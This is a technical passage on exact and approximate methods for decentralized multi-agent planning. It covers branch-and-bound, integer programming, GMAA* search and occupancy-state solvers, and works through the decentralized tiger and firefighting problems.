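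You et al. tested the method on a navigation task in which two agents cross a road network where some roads may be blocked. The largest version had 14 uncertain roads and more than ten million states. Over ten runs, the method earned an average of 873 in about 28 minutes. The starting policies alone earned 517, and an earlier alternating method based on random simulation earned 531 in about 69 minutes. On the smallest version, an alternating method with a more exact single-agent solver earned slightly more (918 against 913) but took 24 seconds instead of 2. An optimal search method ran out of memory on that version even with a horizon of 10. The new method guarantees only an equilibrium, and it doesn't apply to problems with noisy observations, such as the tiger problem.

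### Branch and bound

To prove that a joint policy is optimal, a planner has to rule out all the others, preferably in large groups. *Heuristic Search for Identical Payoff Bayesian Games* (Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues, 2010) does this with an algorithm called Bayesian game branch and bound (BaGaBaB). The algorithm builds a joint policy by assigning a joint action to one joint type after another. It computes an upper bound on the value of any completion of each partial policy, and always extends the partial policy with the highest bound. Once it has a complete policy, it can discard every partial policy whose bound is no higher than the complete policy's value.

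The bound comes from a team that knows its joint type. Write $C_\theta(a) = P(\theta)\,u(\theta,a)$ for what a joint type contributes to the expected payoff. For joint types without an assigned joint action, the simplest version of the bound adds up the highest contributions:

$$f = \sum_{\text{assigned } \theta} C_\theta(a_\theta) + \sum_{\text{other } \theta} \max_{a} C_\theta(a).$$

Before any assignment, this is the value of sharing all histories, which is 17.02 in the tiger game.

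A tighter bound takes the maximum for each remaining joint type over only the joint actions that are consistent with the actions the agents are already committed to.

Suppose that in the tiger game the planner has already found the policy worth 9.19 and now considers having both agents listen after (LL, LL). The simple bound for this branch is 11.29, so the branch still seems able to beat that policy. The tighter bound also requires each agent to listen after LL when its partner has a mixed history. This lowers the bound to 8.97, so the planner can discard the branch.

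The full game has 16 joint types, but four assignments are enough to fix both agents' policies. On the way to the optimum, the tighter bound falls as follows:

| Joint type assigned | Joint action | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.02 |
| (LL, LL) | Both open right | 16.59 |
| (RR, RR) | Both open left | 13.83 |
| (LR, LR) | Both listen | 11.51 |
| (RL, RL) | Both listen | 9.19 |

The last bound is exact because the policy is complete. The search also extends six other partial policies, whose bounds are above 9.19. In total, it extends ten partial policies, counting the empty one, and computes bounds for 90 extensions instead of evaluating 6,561 joint policies. This is not much better than trying each of one agent's 81 policies and computing the other agent's best response, but the difference can become large in bigger games.

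The order of the joint types affects the size of the search. The order in the table gives the shortest possible tree, but each step has the full nine branches. The planner can instead start with the joint types whose best and worst contributions differ most, to make the most important decisions early. It then skips any joint type whose actions are already fixed.

### How much the bounds help

Oliehoek and colleagues compared BaGaBaB with brute-force evaluation of all joint policies. In one set of tests, they generated 100 random two-agent games of each size, with payoffs drawn uniformly between −10 and 10. They stopped brute force after 36 seconds per game and extrapolated its full running time from the share of policies evaluated.

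With three types and more than five actions per agent, BaGaBaB was up to three orders of magnitude faster. With three actions and four to eight types, the advantage was smaller, and the running time rose steeply with the number of types. More types mean more joint policies, which slows brute force too, but they also weaken the bound because every unassigned joint type adds its own overestimate. The tighter bound takes longer to compute than the simple one, but it usually saved time overall, especially with many types.

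Games from planning problems were much easier to solve. The researchers collected them from forward passes through three benchmarks: navigation on a small grid, firefighting and trash collection. The largest had 256 joint types and nine joint actions, which for two agents means 16 types and three actions each. BaGaBaB was more than ten orders of magnitude faster than brute force on the larger games, and up to twelve orders faster. In these games a few joint types have most of the probability and some joint actions are far better than others, so a good policy found early rules out many alternatives.

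The speedups over brute force would be smaller against a better baseline. On a game of the largest size, listing one agent's policies and computing the other's best responses would be about ten million times faster than brute force. In the best case, the speedup over this baseline would still be several orders of magnitude. The speedups were smaller for games that arise when a planner builds policies backwards from the last stage. On the box-pushing problem, with 25 joint types and 9 or 16 joint actions, the speedup was about one order of magnitude.

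The bounds help least when the agents would gain a lot from sharing their types, when many joint types are about equally likely, or when there are many agents. The number of joint types is exponential in the number of agents, and extending one partial policy can take on the order of $|\Theta_*|^n |\mathcal{A}_*|^{2n}$ steps. With three types and three actions per agent, this equals the number of joint policies, about 2.8 × 10¹¹ for eight agents. In the worst case the search is no better than brute force. Oliehoek and colleagues later tested the search on random games whose payoffs were sums of terms involving two agents each, and an exact method that used this structure was consistently faster.

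### Constraints and integer programs

A planner can also convert the game into a weighted constraint satisfaction problem, a more general problem with its own solvers, in which the goal is to choose values for a set of variables that minimize the total cost of all constraints. Each type of each agent becomes a variable, and its value is the action the agent takes. Each joint type becomes a constraint, and its cost is the difference between the highest contribution that joint type could make and the contribution it makes under the chosen actions. The tiger game has eight variables and 16 constraints. Its lowest total cost is about 7.8, the difference between the sum of the highest contributions, 17.02, and the value of the best joint policy, 9.19.

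Solvers for such problems also use branch and bound, but they get better bounds by moving costs from constraints to variables. For example, if the first agent listens after hearing LR, it misses the chance to open a door with a partner that heard LL or RR. Opening a door is even worse, because the partner's best action depends on which sounds the partner heard. Every action therefore loses at least 1.16. The same holds after RL, and every action loses at least 0.21 after LL or RR. These losses come from different joint types, so they add up to 2.74, which lowers the bound from 17.02 to 14.27 before the solver has assigned any action.

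In 2010, Kumar and Zilberstein applied a more elaborate version of this technique, existential directional arc consistency (EDAC), to a step of backward planning. Oliehoek and colleagues point out that this step amounts to solving a collection of cooperative Bayesian games. EDAC can be very effective with two agents, because each joint type then links only two variables, but Oliehoek and colleagues note that it offers no such advantage with more agents.

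One can also write the game as an integer program, a linear optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let $x_i(\theta_i, a_i)$ be 1 if agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ for type $\theta_i$, and 0 otherwise. Let $y(\theta, a)$ be 1 if the team takes joint action $a$ for joint type $\theta$. The program is

$$\max \sum_{\theta} \sum_{a} P(\theta)\, u(\theta, a)\, y(\theta, a)$$

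subject to

$$\sum_{a_i} x_i(\theta_i, a_i) = 1, \qquad \sum_{a_{-i}} y(\theta, (a_i, a_{-i})) = x_i(\theta_i, a_i), \qquad y \ge 0, \quad x_i \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The first condition gives each type one action. The second makes the joint actions agree with the individual policies. The tiger game needs 24 $x$ variables and 144 $y$ variables.

A solver first drops the whole-number requirement, which leaves a linear program it can solve efficiently. Its optimal value is an upper bound on the value of the team optimum. If the solution is all whole numbers, it is a team optimum. Otherwise the solver picks a fractional variable, tries it at 0 and at 1, and continues with branch and bound. MacDermed and Isbell (2013), in *Point Based Value Iteration with Optimal Belief Compression for Dec-POMDPs*, give an integer program for these games and report that its linear version very often has a whole-number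 solution.

The tiger game is one of these easy cases. With the actions ordered left door, listen, right door, its payoffs are supermodular, meaning that for either position of the tiger, the gain from moving one agent's action a step to the right never falls when its partner's action moves to the right. For two agents with ordered actions and supermodular payoffs, the linear program always has a whole-number optimum, so here it gives 9.19 without branching. This makes the tiger game a convenient example but a poor test of how a solver performs on hard games.

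### Sampling policies

Cross-entropy optimization searches by random sampling. The planner keeps a probability distribution over joint policies, for example with separate action probabilities for each type of each agent. It draws a batch of joint policies, evaluates them, and selects the best few. It then shifts the probabilities towards the actions common in that selection and draws again. Over many rounds, the samples concentrate on one joint policy.

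Because the method can change several agents' policies in the same sample, it can leave an equilibrium where alternating maximization would get stuck. But it can also settle too early on a poor policy, and it provides no upper bound. There is little published evidence of how it performs on these games. Oliehoek and colleagues tested it on random games with pairwise payoffs, with 1,000 games per setting and five seconds allowed per game. Cross-entropy and alternating maximization both found substantially worse solutions than message passing on factor graphs, and were slower on all but the smallest games.

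### Choosing a method

When agents have few types, the simplest method is to list every combination of policies for all agents but one and compute the last agent's best response to each. This always finds the team optimum and needs no special software. For two agents with three actions each, it is practical up to about 16 types per agent.

With more types, alternating maximization with many restarts is a good first choice if the planner doesn't need a proof of optimality, since each step takes little computation. An upper bound on the optimal value can then show how much the resulting policy might still improve. In the tiger game, the bound is 14.27, so a policy worth 9.19 is at most 5.08 below the optimum.

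If the solution must be provably optimal, the planner needs an exact method. Constraint solvers suit games with two agents, and an integer program is worth trying when its linear relaxation gives a tight bound. BaGaBaB works best when the prior and payoffs clearly favour some joint actions. It can also return the next-best policy on request, which a search over several stages can use. With many agents, even the payoff table becomes too large, and the planner has to exploit independence among the agents.

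A proof of optimality applies only to the game as given. With QMDP payoffs, for example, even exact solutions lead to a poor plan for the four-stage tiger problem. An exact solver may therefore help little in a single forward pass with approximate payoffs, and the extra computing time may be better spent on more accurate payoffs.

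## Connecting the games over time

To plan a whole task, the planner must follow a path through the tree of games. It can commit to one decision rule per stage and move on, or it can keep several past policies open and return to an earlier choice if a later game turns out badly. Committing is fast enough for robots to plan during the task. Keeping several policies open takes far more computation, but it can prove that a plan is optimal.

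### Committing to one policy per stage

Emery-Montemerlo and colleagues took the first route in 2004 with the Bayesian game approximation algorithm (BaGA). The robots plan while they act, and at every stage each robot goes through the same loop:

1. It takes a list of the histories that each robot could have by now, with the probability of each combination. All robots hold the same list, because it depends only on the model and on the joint policies used so far.
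2. It builds the game for the current stage, with a heuristic such as QMDP as the payoff.
3. It solves the game. The solution contains a policy for every robot, including itself.
4. It looks up its actual history in its own policy and takes the action it finds there.
5. It extends each history on the list with the action that the solution prescribes and with every possible next observation. It then drops or merges unlikely histories to keep the list short.

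A robot knows its own history, but the game must also include the other histories it could have had, because its partner does not know which one is real and chooses a policy that allows for all of them. The robot therefore has to work out the whole joint policy to predict what its partner will do.

The robots can run the loop without communicating. If they are able to communicate, they can share their histories from time to time, which reduces the list to a single joint history from which it grows again. In the tiger game after two rounds of listening, sharing raises the expected payoff from 9.19 to 17.02, so at the last stage it is worth doing if communicating reduces the payoff by less than 7.83. In her 2005 doctoral thesis, Rosemary Emery-Montemerlo added communication policies that weigh the expected gain against the bandwidth used. She also used the algorithm to control simulated and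 physical robots in real time in a series of tag problems.

Oliehoek and colleagues point out in their paper on Q-value functions that BaGA is a forward pass with two shortcuts. It drops or merges unlikely histories, and it solves each game by alternating maximization, which may stop at a poor equilibrium. Even without these shortcuts, a forward pass can't revise earlier decisions. With QMDP payoffs, the agents open a door too early in the four-stage tiger problem, and solving the last game exactly doesn't help because the mistake occurs in the previous game.

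### When the robots solve different games

In a Bayesian game, the agents may hold different beliefs about the state. One may think the tiger is on the left and the other that it is on the right, and a good joint policy accounts for this. But they must agree on the game itself, including its prior and payoffs, and on the solution they have chosen.

Suppose both agents have listened twice and each solves the same game by alternating maximization, but from different random starting points. One finds the team optimum, worth 9.19, and the other finds the equilibrium in which both agents always open the left door, worth −15. If each carries out its part of the plan it found, their expected reward is −42.32, which is worse than under either plan. If one always opens the left door and the other always opens the right, they are certain to lose 100. Agents that plan separately therefore need the same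 starting points and the same rule for breaking ties.

When the robots share some of their data and some messages don't arrive, they may no longer agree on what all of them know, which makes it harder to keep the games identical. One online planner for Dec-POMDPs avoids this problem by choosing actions using only information that all agents have in common. This keeps the agents coordinated, but the planner can't use anything they have not shared.

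In *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (December 2025), Moshe Rafaeli Shimron and Vadim Indelman try to use the unshared data as well. In their setting, each agent chooses a joint action (or a fixed sequence of them) for the whole team and carries out its own part. The choice is consistent if all agents pick the same joint action. It is also optimal if that action is the best one given all the agents' combined observations.

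Their example of two agents looking for fires shows that a consistent choice may be a poor one. Each agent has seen that its own cell is empty but has not told the other. Because each is unsure about its partner's cell, both choose the joint action in which they swap places. This is consistent, but if they had shared their observations, they would have known that both cells were empty and both gone to look at a third cell instead.

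Their algorithm, described for two agents, works in three steps:

1. The agent lists the data its partner might hold but has not shared. For each possibility, it computes the joint action that would be best if both agents knew everything. This gives a probability that each joint action is the best one.
2. If the most likely joint action has a probability above $1 - \varepsilon$, where the user sets $\varepsilon$, the agent selects it. Otherwise it communicates.
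3. It repeats the calculation from its partner's point of view to check that the partner would select the same joint action.

If a joint action has probability 1 in the first step, it is certainly the best one, because the partner's actual data is among the possibilities the agent considered. After choosing a joint action, the agents can still consider whether sharing more data would improve the expected result.

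The tiger problem shows why the third step is necessary. Suppose both agents have listened once, only one stage is left, and the first agent heard the tiger on the left. If its partner heard the same, both should open the right door. If the partner heard the tiger on the right, both should listen. The first case has probability 0.745, so with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ the agent would choose to open the right door. By the same reasoning, a partner that heard the tiger on the right would choose to open the left door. Without the check, the agents would open different doors in 25.5% of cases.

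The method compares the chosen actions with the best fixed sequence, which does not adapt to what the agents observe later. A policy for a Bayesian game specifies each agent's action for each of its histories, so the agents do not have to agree on a joint action, but they must agree on the game.

### Keeping the best few policies

A planner can keep the $k$ best joint policies of each game, build a separate next-stage game for each policy, and compare the complete plans at the end. With $k = 1$ this is the forward pass, and with no limit on $k$ it is a full search.

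Oliehoek and colleagues tried values of $k$ from 1 to 5. When the tiger starts on the left with probability 0.8 and there are three stages, the planner found the optimal plan for every $k$ with QBG, from $k = 2$ with QPOMDP, and only at $k = 5$ with QMDP. In all their experiments, $k = 2$ was enough with QPOMDP or QBG.

In the standard four-stage tiger problem, however, keeping five policies did not improve the QMDP plan. The optimal plan has both agents listen a third time. Under QMDP, this is worth 11.19 less than opening a door after two matching sounds, and more than twenty other joint policies rank above it. In four of these, for example, one agent opens a door after only one of the two matching pairs of sounds. A planner would have to keep all the higher-ranked policies to reach the optimal one.

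Limiting $k$ also does not guarantee a short running time. With $k = 5$, there can be 125 games at the fourth stage, and brute force must check 43 million joint policies for each. In a firefighting problem with four houses and four stages, the planner using QMDP and $k = 3$ did not finish within five days.

### Generalized multi-agent A*

To guarantee an optimal plan, the planner has to consider every past policy except those it can prove are safe to ignore. In 2005, Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein adapted A*, a standard search algorithm, for this. A* first explores the partial solution that looks most promising, based on an optimistic estimate of how good the complete solution could be. Oliehoek and colleagues extended this method to generalized multi-agent A* (GMAA*), which covers both the full search and the forward pass.

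The search keeps a list of past policies and gives each an upper bound on the value of any complete plan that begins with it. If the past policy $\varphi^t$ is extended by the joint policy $\beta$ of its next game, the bound for the result is

$$\hat V(\varphi^{t+1}) = V^{0 \dots t-1}(\varphi^t) + \sum_{\vec\theta^{\,t}} P(\vec\theta^{\,t} \mid b^0, \varphi^t)\, \hat Q\big(\vec\theta^{\,t}, \beta(\vec\theta^{\,t})\big).$$

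The first term is the expected reward of the stages before $t$, which the planner can compute exactly. The second is the expected payoff of $\beta$ in the game, where the payoff $\hat Q$ contains the heuristic. In words, the algorithm is:

1. Put the empty past policy on the list, and set the value of the best complete plan so far to minus infinity.
2. Select the past policy with the highest bound. If there is a tie, prefer the one that covers more stages.
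3. Build its game and generate every joint policy of that game. Each one extends the past policy by a stage, which gives one child.
4. If the children still lack a stage, add those whose bounds exceed the value of the best complete plan to the list.
5. If the children are complete plans, look only at the best one. If it beats the best plan so far, store it and delete every past policy whose bound is too low to beat it.
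6. Remove the selected past policy from the list, and go back to step 2 until the list is empty.

The preference for longer past policies in step 2 helps the search find a complete plan early, so that it can start deleting others.

Oliehoek and colleagues prove that the search finds an optimal plan if the payoffs have the form

$$\hat Q(\vec\theta^{\,t}, a) = R(\vec\theta^{\,t}, a) + \sum_{o} P(o \mid \vec\theta^{\,t}, a)\, \hat V(\vec\theta^{\,t+1}),$$

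where $\hat V(\vec\theta^{\,t+1})$ is never lower than the reward that an optimal plan $\pi^*$ would earn from that joint history on. The immediate reward has to be exact, and only the estimate of later rewards may be too high. QMDP, QPOMDP and QBG all meet this condition.

This is enough because, until the search has stored an optimal plan, the list always contains a past policy that agrees with $\pi^*$. Its bound is at least $V(\pi^*)$, so the search can delete this policy only after finding a complete plan with at least that value, which would itself be optimal. Otherwise the search eventually selects the policy, and one of its children agrees with $\pi^*$ for one more stage. A complete plan has no later rewards to estimate, so its bound is its true value.

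The difficulty lies in step 3. A past policy that covers $t$ stages can have

$$|\mathcal{A}_*|^{\,n|\mathcal{O}_*|^t}$$

children, which is doubly exponential in $t$. In the tiger problem, the empty past policy has nine children, but a past policy that covers four stages has 1.9 × 10¹⁵. In 2008, Seuken and Zilberstein concluded that a search of this kind could at best solve problems one stage longer than brute force could.

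In the experiments with different heuristics, nearly all the policies evaluated were in the last stage. In the four-stage tiger problem with QBG, the search evaluated 301,333,698 policies: 9 for the first stage, 81 for the second, 6,561 for the third, and 43,046,721 for each of seven last-stage games. There were 13 last-stage games with QPOMDP and 872 with QMDP. The search generates all 43 million joint policies for each of these games, although it needs only the best one.

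### Generating one child at a time

Incremental expansion avoids most of this work. All children of a past policy share the same reward so far, so their bounds rank them in the same order as their expected payoffs in the game. If a solver can return the game's joint policies from best to worst, the search can create the children in that order and stop when the rest are not worth exploring.

When the search selects a past policy, it obtains only the best joint policy of its game and creates one child. It then lowers the parent's bound to the child's and puts the parent back on the list. The parent serves as a placeholder for the children not yet created, none of which can have a higher bound. If the search selects the placeholder, it creates the next-best child and lowers the bound again.

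The three-stage tiger problem with QMDP is small enough to follow by hand. QMDP adds 20 for every stage after the current one, so if both agents listen at the first stage, the bound is −2 + 40 = 38. The search begins as follows:

| Step | Past policy selected | Next-best policy in its game | Bound of the new child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty | Both listen | 38 |
| 2 | Listen | Both always listen | 16 |
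| 3 | Empty | Both open left | 25 |
| 4 | Both open left | Both always listen | 3 |
| 5 | Empty | Both open right | 25 |
| 6 | Both open right | Both always listen | 3 |
| 7 | Empty | One opens a door, the other listens | −6 |
| 8 | Listen twice | Open a door after two matching sounds | 5.19 |

After step 1, the new child and the placeholder for the empty past policy both have a bound of 38. The search selects the child because it covers more stages. In step 2, the best continuation has a bound of only 16, so in step 3 the search returns to the first stage to check whether opening a door there is better. It evaluates opening each door before the bound of the empty past policy drops to −6. At that point, listening twice has the highest bound.

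Step 8 gives the first complete plan, worth 5.19, and the search deletes every past policy whose bound is below that value. Only the placeholder for "listen" remains, with a bound of 16. This placeholder represents the 80 joint policies for the second stage other than always listening.

The search can now limit the solver to policies that could still lead to a plan worth at least 5.19, the value of the best plan so far. Listening at the first stage gives a reward of −2, so a second-stage policy needs a bound of at least 7.19 for the rest of the task. The heuristic contributes 20 to that bound, so the policy's immediate reward must be at least −12.81. Fifteen more policies meet this condition. In the first, which bounds the value of the whole plan at 13.25, one agent opens a door after one of the two possible sounds and the agents otherwise listen. In the last, which gives a bound of 5.83,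 each agent opens the door opposite the sound it heard. Each of the fifteen policies leads to a last-stage game, but none of these games yields a plan better than 5.19, so the search ends.

Without incremental expansion, the search would generate all nine children of the empty past policy, 81 children for each of three past policies at the second stage, and 6,561 for each of 16 past policies at the last stage. The total is 105,228, which matches the number in Oliehoek and colleagues' experiments. With incremental expansion, the search generates 22 partial plans and solves 16 last-stage games for their best policy. A tighter heuristic also shortens the search. With QPOMDP, it covers only one game per stage, for a total of 9 + 81 + 6,561 = 6,651 policies.

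Oliehoek and colleagues prove that incremental expansion does not change the order in which the search selects past policies, apart from its visits to placeholders. The search therefore finds an optimal plan under the same condition as before.

They adapted BaGaBaB, their branch-and-bound solver for a single game, to return the policies in order. The solver normally discards any partial policy that cannot lead to the best solution. The adapted version has to keep these policies because one of them may lead to the second- or tenth-best solution. It also keeps its search tree between calls, so it can find the next policy without starting again.

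At the last stage, the solver can also use an upper bound. No policy for the last game can earn more than the past policy's bound minus its reward so far, so the solver can stop when it finds a policy that earns this much.

Incremental expansion does not always save time. If the search needs nearly all the children, generating them one by one takes longer than generating them together. The first policy can also be slow to find when the game is large, because the solver has to prove that no other policy is better.

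### Three burning houses

The firefighting problem shows how large the saving can be. Two agents face a row of three houses, each with a fire level from 0 to 2. At every stage each agent goes to one house, and the team loses a point for each level of fire in each house. Fires grow and spread to neighbouring houses. One agent may need several visits to put out a fire, while two agents at the same house put it out completely. Each agent observes only whether it sees flames at the house it went to. It sees them with probability 0.2 when there is no fire and 0.8 when the fire is at its highest level.

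In an optimal three-stage plan, one agent goes to the middle house, which keeps the fire from spreading to either side. The other goes to the third house, stays there if it sees flames, and otherwise moves to the first.

With four stages there are about 2 × 10¹⁴ joint policies. Oliehoek and colleagues measured how long three versions of GMAA* took to find an optimal plan, using QBG as the heuristic:

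| Version | Search time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Basic search | 1,001.53 |
| With lossless clustering | 950.51 |
| With lossless clustering and incremental expansion | 1.00 |

Clustering merges equivalent histories, so it has little effect in this version of the problem, where no two histories are equivalent. The 5% saving comes from building each game by extending the previous one rather than from scratch. Incremental expansion makes the search about 950 times faster. Computing the heuristic took a further 0.65 seconds.

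The difference comes from 12 last-stage games, which account for all but 26,577 of the 516,587,229 evaluated policies counted earlier for this problem. The basic search evaluates every joint policy in these games, whereas a branch-and-bound solver rules out most of the policies in large groups.

### Fixing one action at a time

Incremental expansion still treats a whole decision rule as a single step, so the search over past policies has to start a second search inside the game to find the next rule. Small-step multi-agent A\*, which Koops and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two searches. Each step fixes one agent's action for one history. The search orders these steps by stage, then by agent, and then by history (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024, *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**).

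In the tiger problem, the search first chooses the first agent's action at stage 0 and then the second agent's. At stage 1 it chooses what the first agent does after hearing the tiger on the left, then what it does after hearing it on the right, and then does the same for the second agent. Every node has only three children, one for each action. The tree is deeper in return:

| Stage | Children per node when a step is a whole decision rule | Small steps needed for the stage | Children generated on one path through the stage |
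|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 81 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 6,561 | 8 | 24 |
| 3 | 4.3 × 10⁷ | 16 | 48 |
| 4 | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ | 32 | 96 |

A complete plan for four stages takes 30 small steps. If the heuristic always identified the right action, the search would generate 90 nodes. The tree has the same number of complete plans at the bottom as before, so the search is still doubly exponential in the worst case. The search saves time when it can use the bounds to reject a bad choice after a few actions, before filling in the rest of the decision rule. The full algorithm, recursive small-step multi-agent A*, also computes its heuristic recursively during the search instead of in advance.

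A loose heuristic is a problem here too, because it gives high bounds to past policies that cover few stages, whose value is still mostly an optimistic estimate. The search keeps returning to these policies, as in steps 3 to 7 of the tiger example, and over a long horizon it may never reach a complete plan.

Koops and colleagues therefore gave up the guarantee of optimality in 2024 and limited how many partial policies the search may explore at each stage. This resembles keeping the $k$ best policies of each game, but the limit applies to the stage as a whole, so the search can put most of its effort where several choices look equally good and little where one is clearly best. In 2005, Szer and colleagues had mentioned another way to speed up the search, which is to multiply the estimate of future reward by a factor below 1. The estimate may then be too low, so the search can miss the optimal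 plan.

To judge the resulting plans, Koops and colleagues ran a second search that computes an upper bound on the optimal value. Its heuristic assumes that the agents learn the true state at regular intervals. More information cannot hurt a team that plans optimally, so the result is never below the optimal value. Each time the agents learn the state, their earlier observations no longer matter, which limits how many joint beliefs the planner must consider. Longer intervals give a tighter bound but take more computation.

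Combining the limited search with policies that depend only on each agent's recent observations produced plans for up to 100 stages on the problem in which two robots push boxes. The values of these plans were only 1% below the upper bound. The exact search with incremental expansion had stopped at four stages on the same problem.

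## Rewriting the sequence as one shared decision problem

A search through the tree of games treats every past policy as a separate node, but many past policies leave the team with the same remaining decision problem. In the tiger problem, which door the agents open at stage 0 doesn't affect later stages, because opening either one resets the tiger. A planner that detects such equivalent policies can plan the later stages once for all of them.

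### What the planner has to remember

Oliehoek (2013), in *Sufficient Plan-Time Statistics for Decentralized POMDPs*, showed that the planner can replace a deterministic past policy $\varphi^t$ with the probability distribution it produces over states and joint observation histories:

$$\sigma_t(s, \vec o) = P(s^t = s, \vec o^{\,t} = \vec o \mid b^0, \varphi^t).$$

He calls this a plan-time sufficient statistic. It is sufficient because it contains everything about the past policy that matters for the remaining stages. When the team adopts the decision rule $\delta$ for stage $t$, the distribution for the next stage is

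$$\sigma_{t+1}(s', (\vec o, o')) = \sum_s P(s', o' \mid s, \delta(\vec o))\, \sigma_t(s, \vec o).$$

We can write this as $\sigma_{t+1} = U(\sigma_t, \delta)$. The planner already does much the same calculation to find a game's prior and joint beliefs. Two past policies with the same $\sigma_t$ therefore lead to the same game, and to the same later games if the team follows the same policy from then on.

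The histories in $\sigma_t$ leave out the agents' past actions. If the histories included these actions, every deterministic past policy would have its own distribution, so no two policies could be merged. The actions can be left out because they affect the future only through the state, and $\sigma_t$ already gives the probability of each state.

In the tiger problem, the reduction can be counted by hand. The nine joint actions at stage 0 lead to only two distributions, one if both agents listen and one if either opens a door. At stage 1, the next distribution depends only on the current one and on the joint histories after which both agents listen. Each agent can listen after one sound, the other or both, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 possibilities. A tenth covers every decision rule under which the agents never listen together. Each of the two distributions therefore leads to ten, giving 20 at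 stage 2, compared with 729 past policies. The same reasoning gives 20 × (15² + 1) = 4,520 distributions at stage 3, compared with 4.8 million past policies. Both counts of distributions match those Oliehoek found by computer.

In other benchmarks the saving ranges from enormous to nothing. These are his counts for stage 2:

| Problem | Past policies | Different distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning hotel customers | about 59,000 | 4 |
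| Tiger | 729 | 20 |
| Navigation on a small grid | about 15,600 | 4,096 |
| Trash collection | 729 | 441 |
| Sharing a broadcast channel | 64 | 56 |
| Firefighting | 729 | 729 |

A search can use the statistic to avoid duplicate work. If two past policies produce the same distribution, the search needs to extend only the one with the higher reward so far. Oliehoek added this check to GMAA\* with incremental expansion. In the four-stage hotel problem with QMDP, the check cut the number of nodes from 22,374 to 14, and the search could now solve the five-stage version, where it had previously run out of memory. In the six-stage tiger problem with QBG, the check cut the number only from 204 to 192, because the tighter heuristic had already kept the search away from most duplicates.

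### A decision maker that observes nothing

The expected reward of a stage depends only on $\sigma_t$ and the decision rule:

$$R(\sigma_t, \delta) = \sum_{s, \vec o} \sigma_t(s, \vec o)\, R(s, \delta(\vec o)).$$

The next distribution also depends only on these two things. Working backwards from the last stage, one can therefore define the best reward the team can still earn by

$$V_t(\sigma) = \max_{\delta} \big[ R(\sigma, \delta) + V_{t+1}(U(\sigma, \delta)) \big], \qquad V_h = 0.$$

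This is a Bellman equation, the standard recursion for planning with a single decision maker. It avoids the circularity of the optimal Q-values because it assigns a value to each distribution instead of to each joint history.

In the three-stage tiger problem, the planner must evaluate two distributions for stage 1. The agents can expect 7.19 from the last two stages if both listened first, and −4 if either agent opened a door. Listening first is therefore worth −2 + 7.19 = 5.19, and opening the same door together is worth −15 − 4 = −19.

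The single decision maker is the planner, and each of its actions is a joint decision rule, though the agents still act on their private histories. The planner works before the task begins, so it receives no observations, and each decision rule leads to exactly one next distribution. *Dec-POMDPs as Non-Observable MDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2014) describes the result as a POMDP in which every observation is the same. Its hidden state is the state of the world together with the joint observation history, and $\sigma_t$ is the planner's belief about it. The paper traces the idea to 1973 work by the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen.

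Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues independently developed the same approach in *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs* (2016). They call the distribution an occupancy state and define it over histories that include actions.

### Why the value is convex

The optimal value $V_t$ is a piecewise linear and convex function of the distribution, which means that it is the maximum of a finite number of linear functions. At the last stage, each decision rule has an expected reward that is linear in $\sigma$, and the team picks the highest. For earlier stages, suppose that the value at stage $t+1$ is the maximum over a finite set of vectors $\mathcal{V}_{t+1}$:

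$$V_{t+1}(\sigma') = \max_{v \in \mathcal{V}_{t+1}} \sum_{s', \vec o\,'} \sigma'(s', \vec o\,')\, v(s', \vec o\,').$$

Each vector $v$ belongs to one joint policy for the remaining stages. Its entries are the expected rewards of that policy for each state and joint history. Substituting this into the Bellman equation gives

$$V_t(\sigma) = \max_{\delta} \max_{v} \sum_{s, \vec o} \sigma(s, \vec o) \Big[ R(s, \delta(\vec o)) + \sum_{s', o'} P(s', o' \mid s, \delta(\vec o))\, v(s', (\vec o, o')) \Big].$$

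The term in brackets does not depend on $\sigma$, so each pair of $\delta$ and $v$ contributes one linear function. There are finitely many pairs, which completes the induction.

Convexity means that uncertainty about the situation can't help the team. Suppose both agents have listened twice and one stage is left, but there is a 50% chance that a fault turned all the sounds into noise. If the agents know whether the fault occurred, they can expect a reward of 9.19 without it and −2 with it, an average of 3.60. If they don't know, the distribution is the average of the two, and their best choice is to listen again, with an expected reward of −2.

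### One game for each vector

For a fixed vector $v$, choosing the decision rule is a cooperative Bayesian game. The types are the observation histories, the prior is $\sigma(\vec o) = \sum_s \sigma(s, \vec o)$, and the payoff is

$$Q_v(\vec o, a) = \sum_s \sigma(s \mid \vec o) \Big[ R(s, a) + \sum_{s', o'} P(s', o' \mid s, a)\, v(s', (\vec o, o')) \Big].$$

The planner can use any solver for single games to solve one such game for each vector, then keep the best result. If $v$ belongs to the later decision rules of an optimal joint policy $\pi^*$, the payoffs are the values $Q^{\pi^*}$ that make a forward pass optimal.

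In the three-stage tiger problem, the same joint history and joint action had two values, −10.78 and −6.75, because the best rule for stage 2 was different in the two cases and each value came from a different vector. Fixing a vector also fixes the later rules, so the payoff has only one value. But the planner can't choose the right vector in advance. There can be one for every joint policy for the remaining stages, so the number of vectors can be doubly exponential unless the planner can discard most of them.

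### An exact solver that uses convexity

Dibangoye and colleagues built a solver called feature-based heuristic search value iteration (FB-HSVI), which keeps a lower and an upper bound on the optimal value. The lower bound is the maximum over the vectors found so far. Each vector describes a policy the team could follow, so it gives a valid lower bound for all distributions, even those the solver has never visited. The solver gets the upper bound by interpolating between values computed at particular distributions. It can do this because the optimal value is convex and so can't rise above a straight line drawn between two such values.

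The solver repeats the following steps:

1. It starts from the initial distribution and picks the decision rule with the highest upper bound.
2. It computes the next distribution and does the same there, until the last stage or until the bounds show that going further is pointless.
3. It returns through the distributions it visited and improves the bounds at each one.

In the experiments, it stopped when the bounds at the initial distribution were within 0.01 of each other. These are some of the longest horizons it solved:

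| Problem | Horizon | Seconds | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 10 | 65.6 | 15.18 |
| Trash collection | 100 | 2.9 | 308.78 |
| Two robots pushing boxes | 10 | 293.7 | 223.74 |
| Mars rovers | 10 | 62.7 | 26.31 |

For comparison, the ten-stage tiger problem has about 10⁹⁷⁶ joint policies, and GMAA\* with incremental expansion had solved the box-pushing problem only up to four stages.

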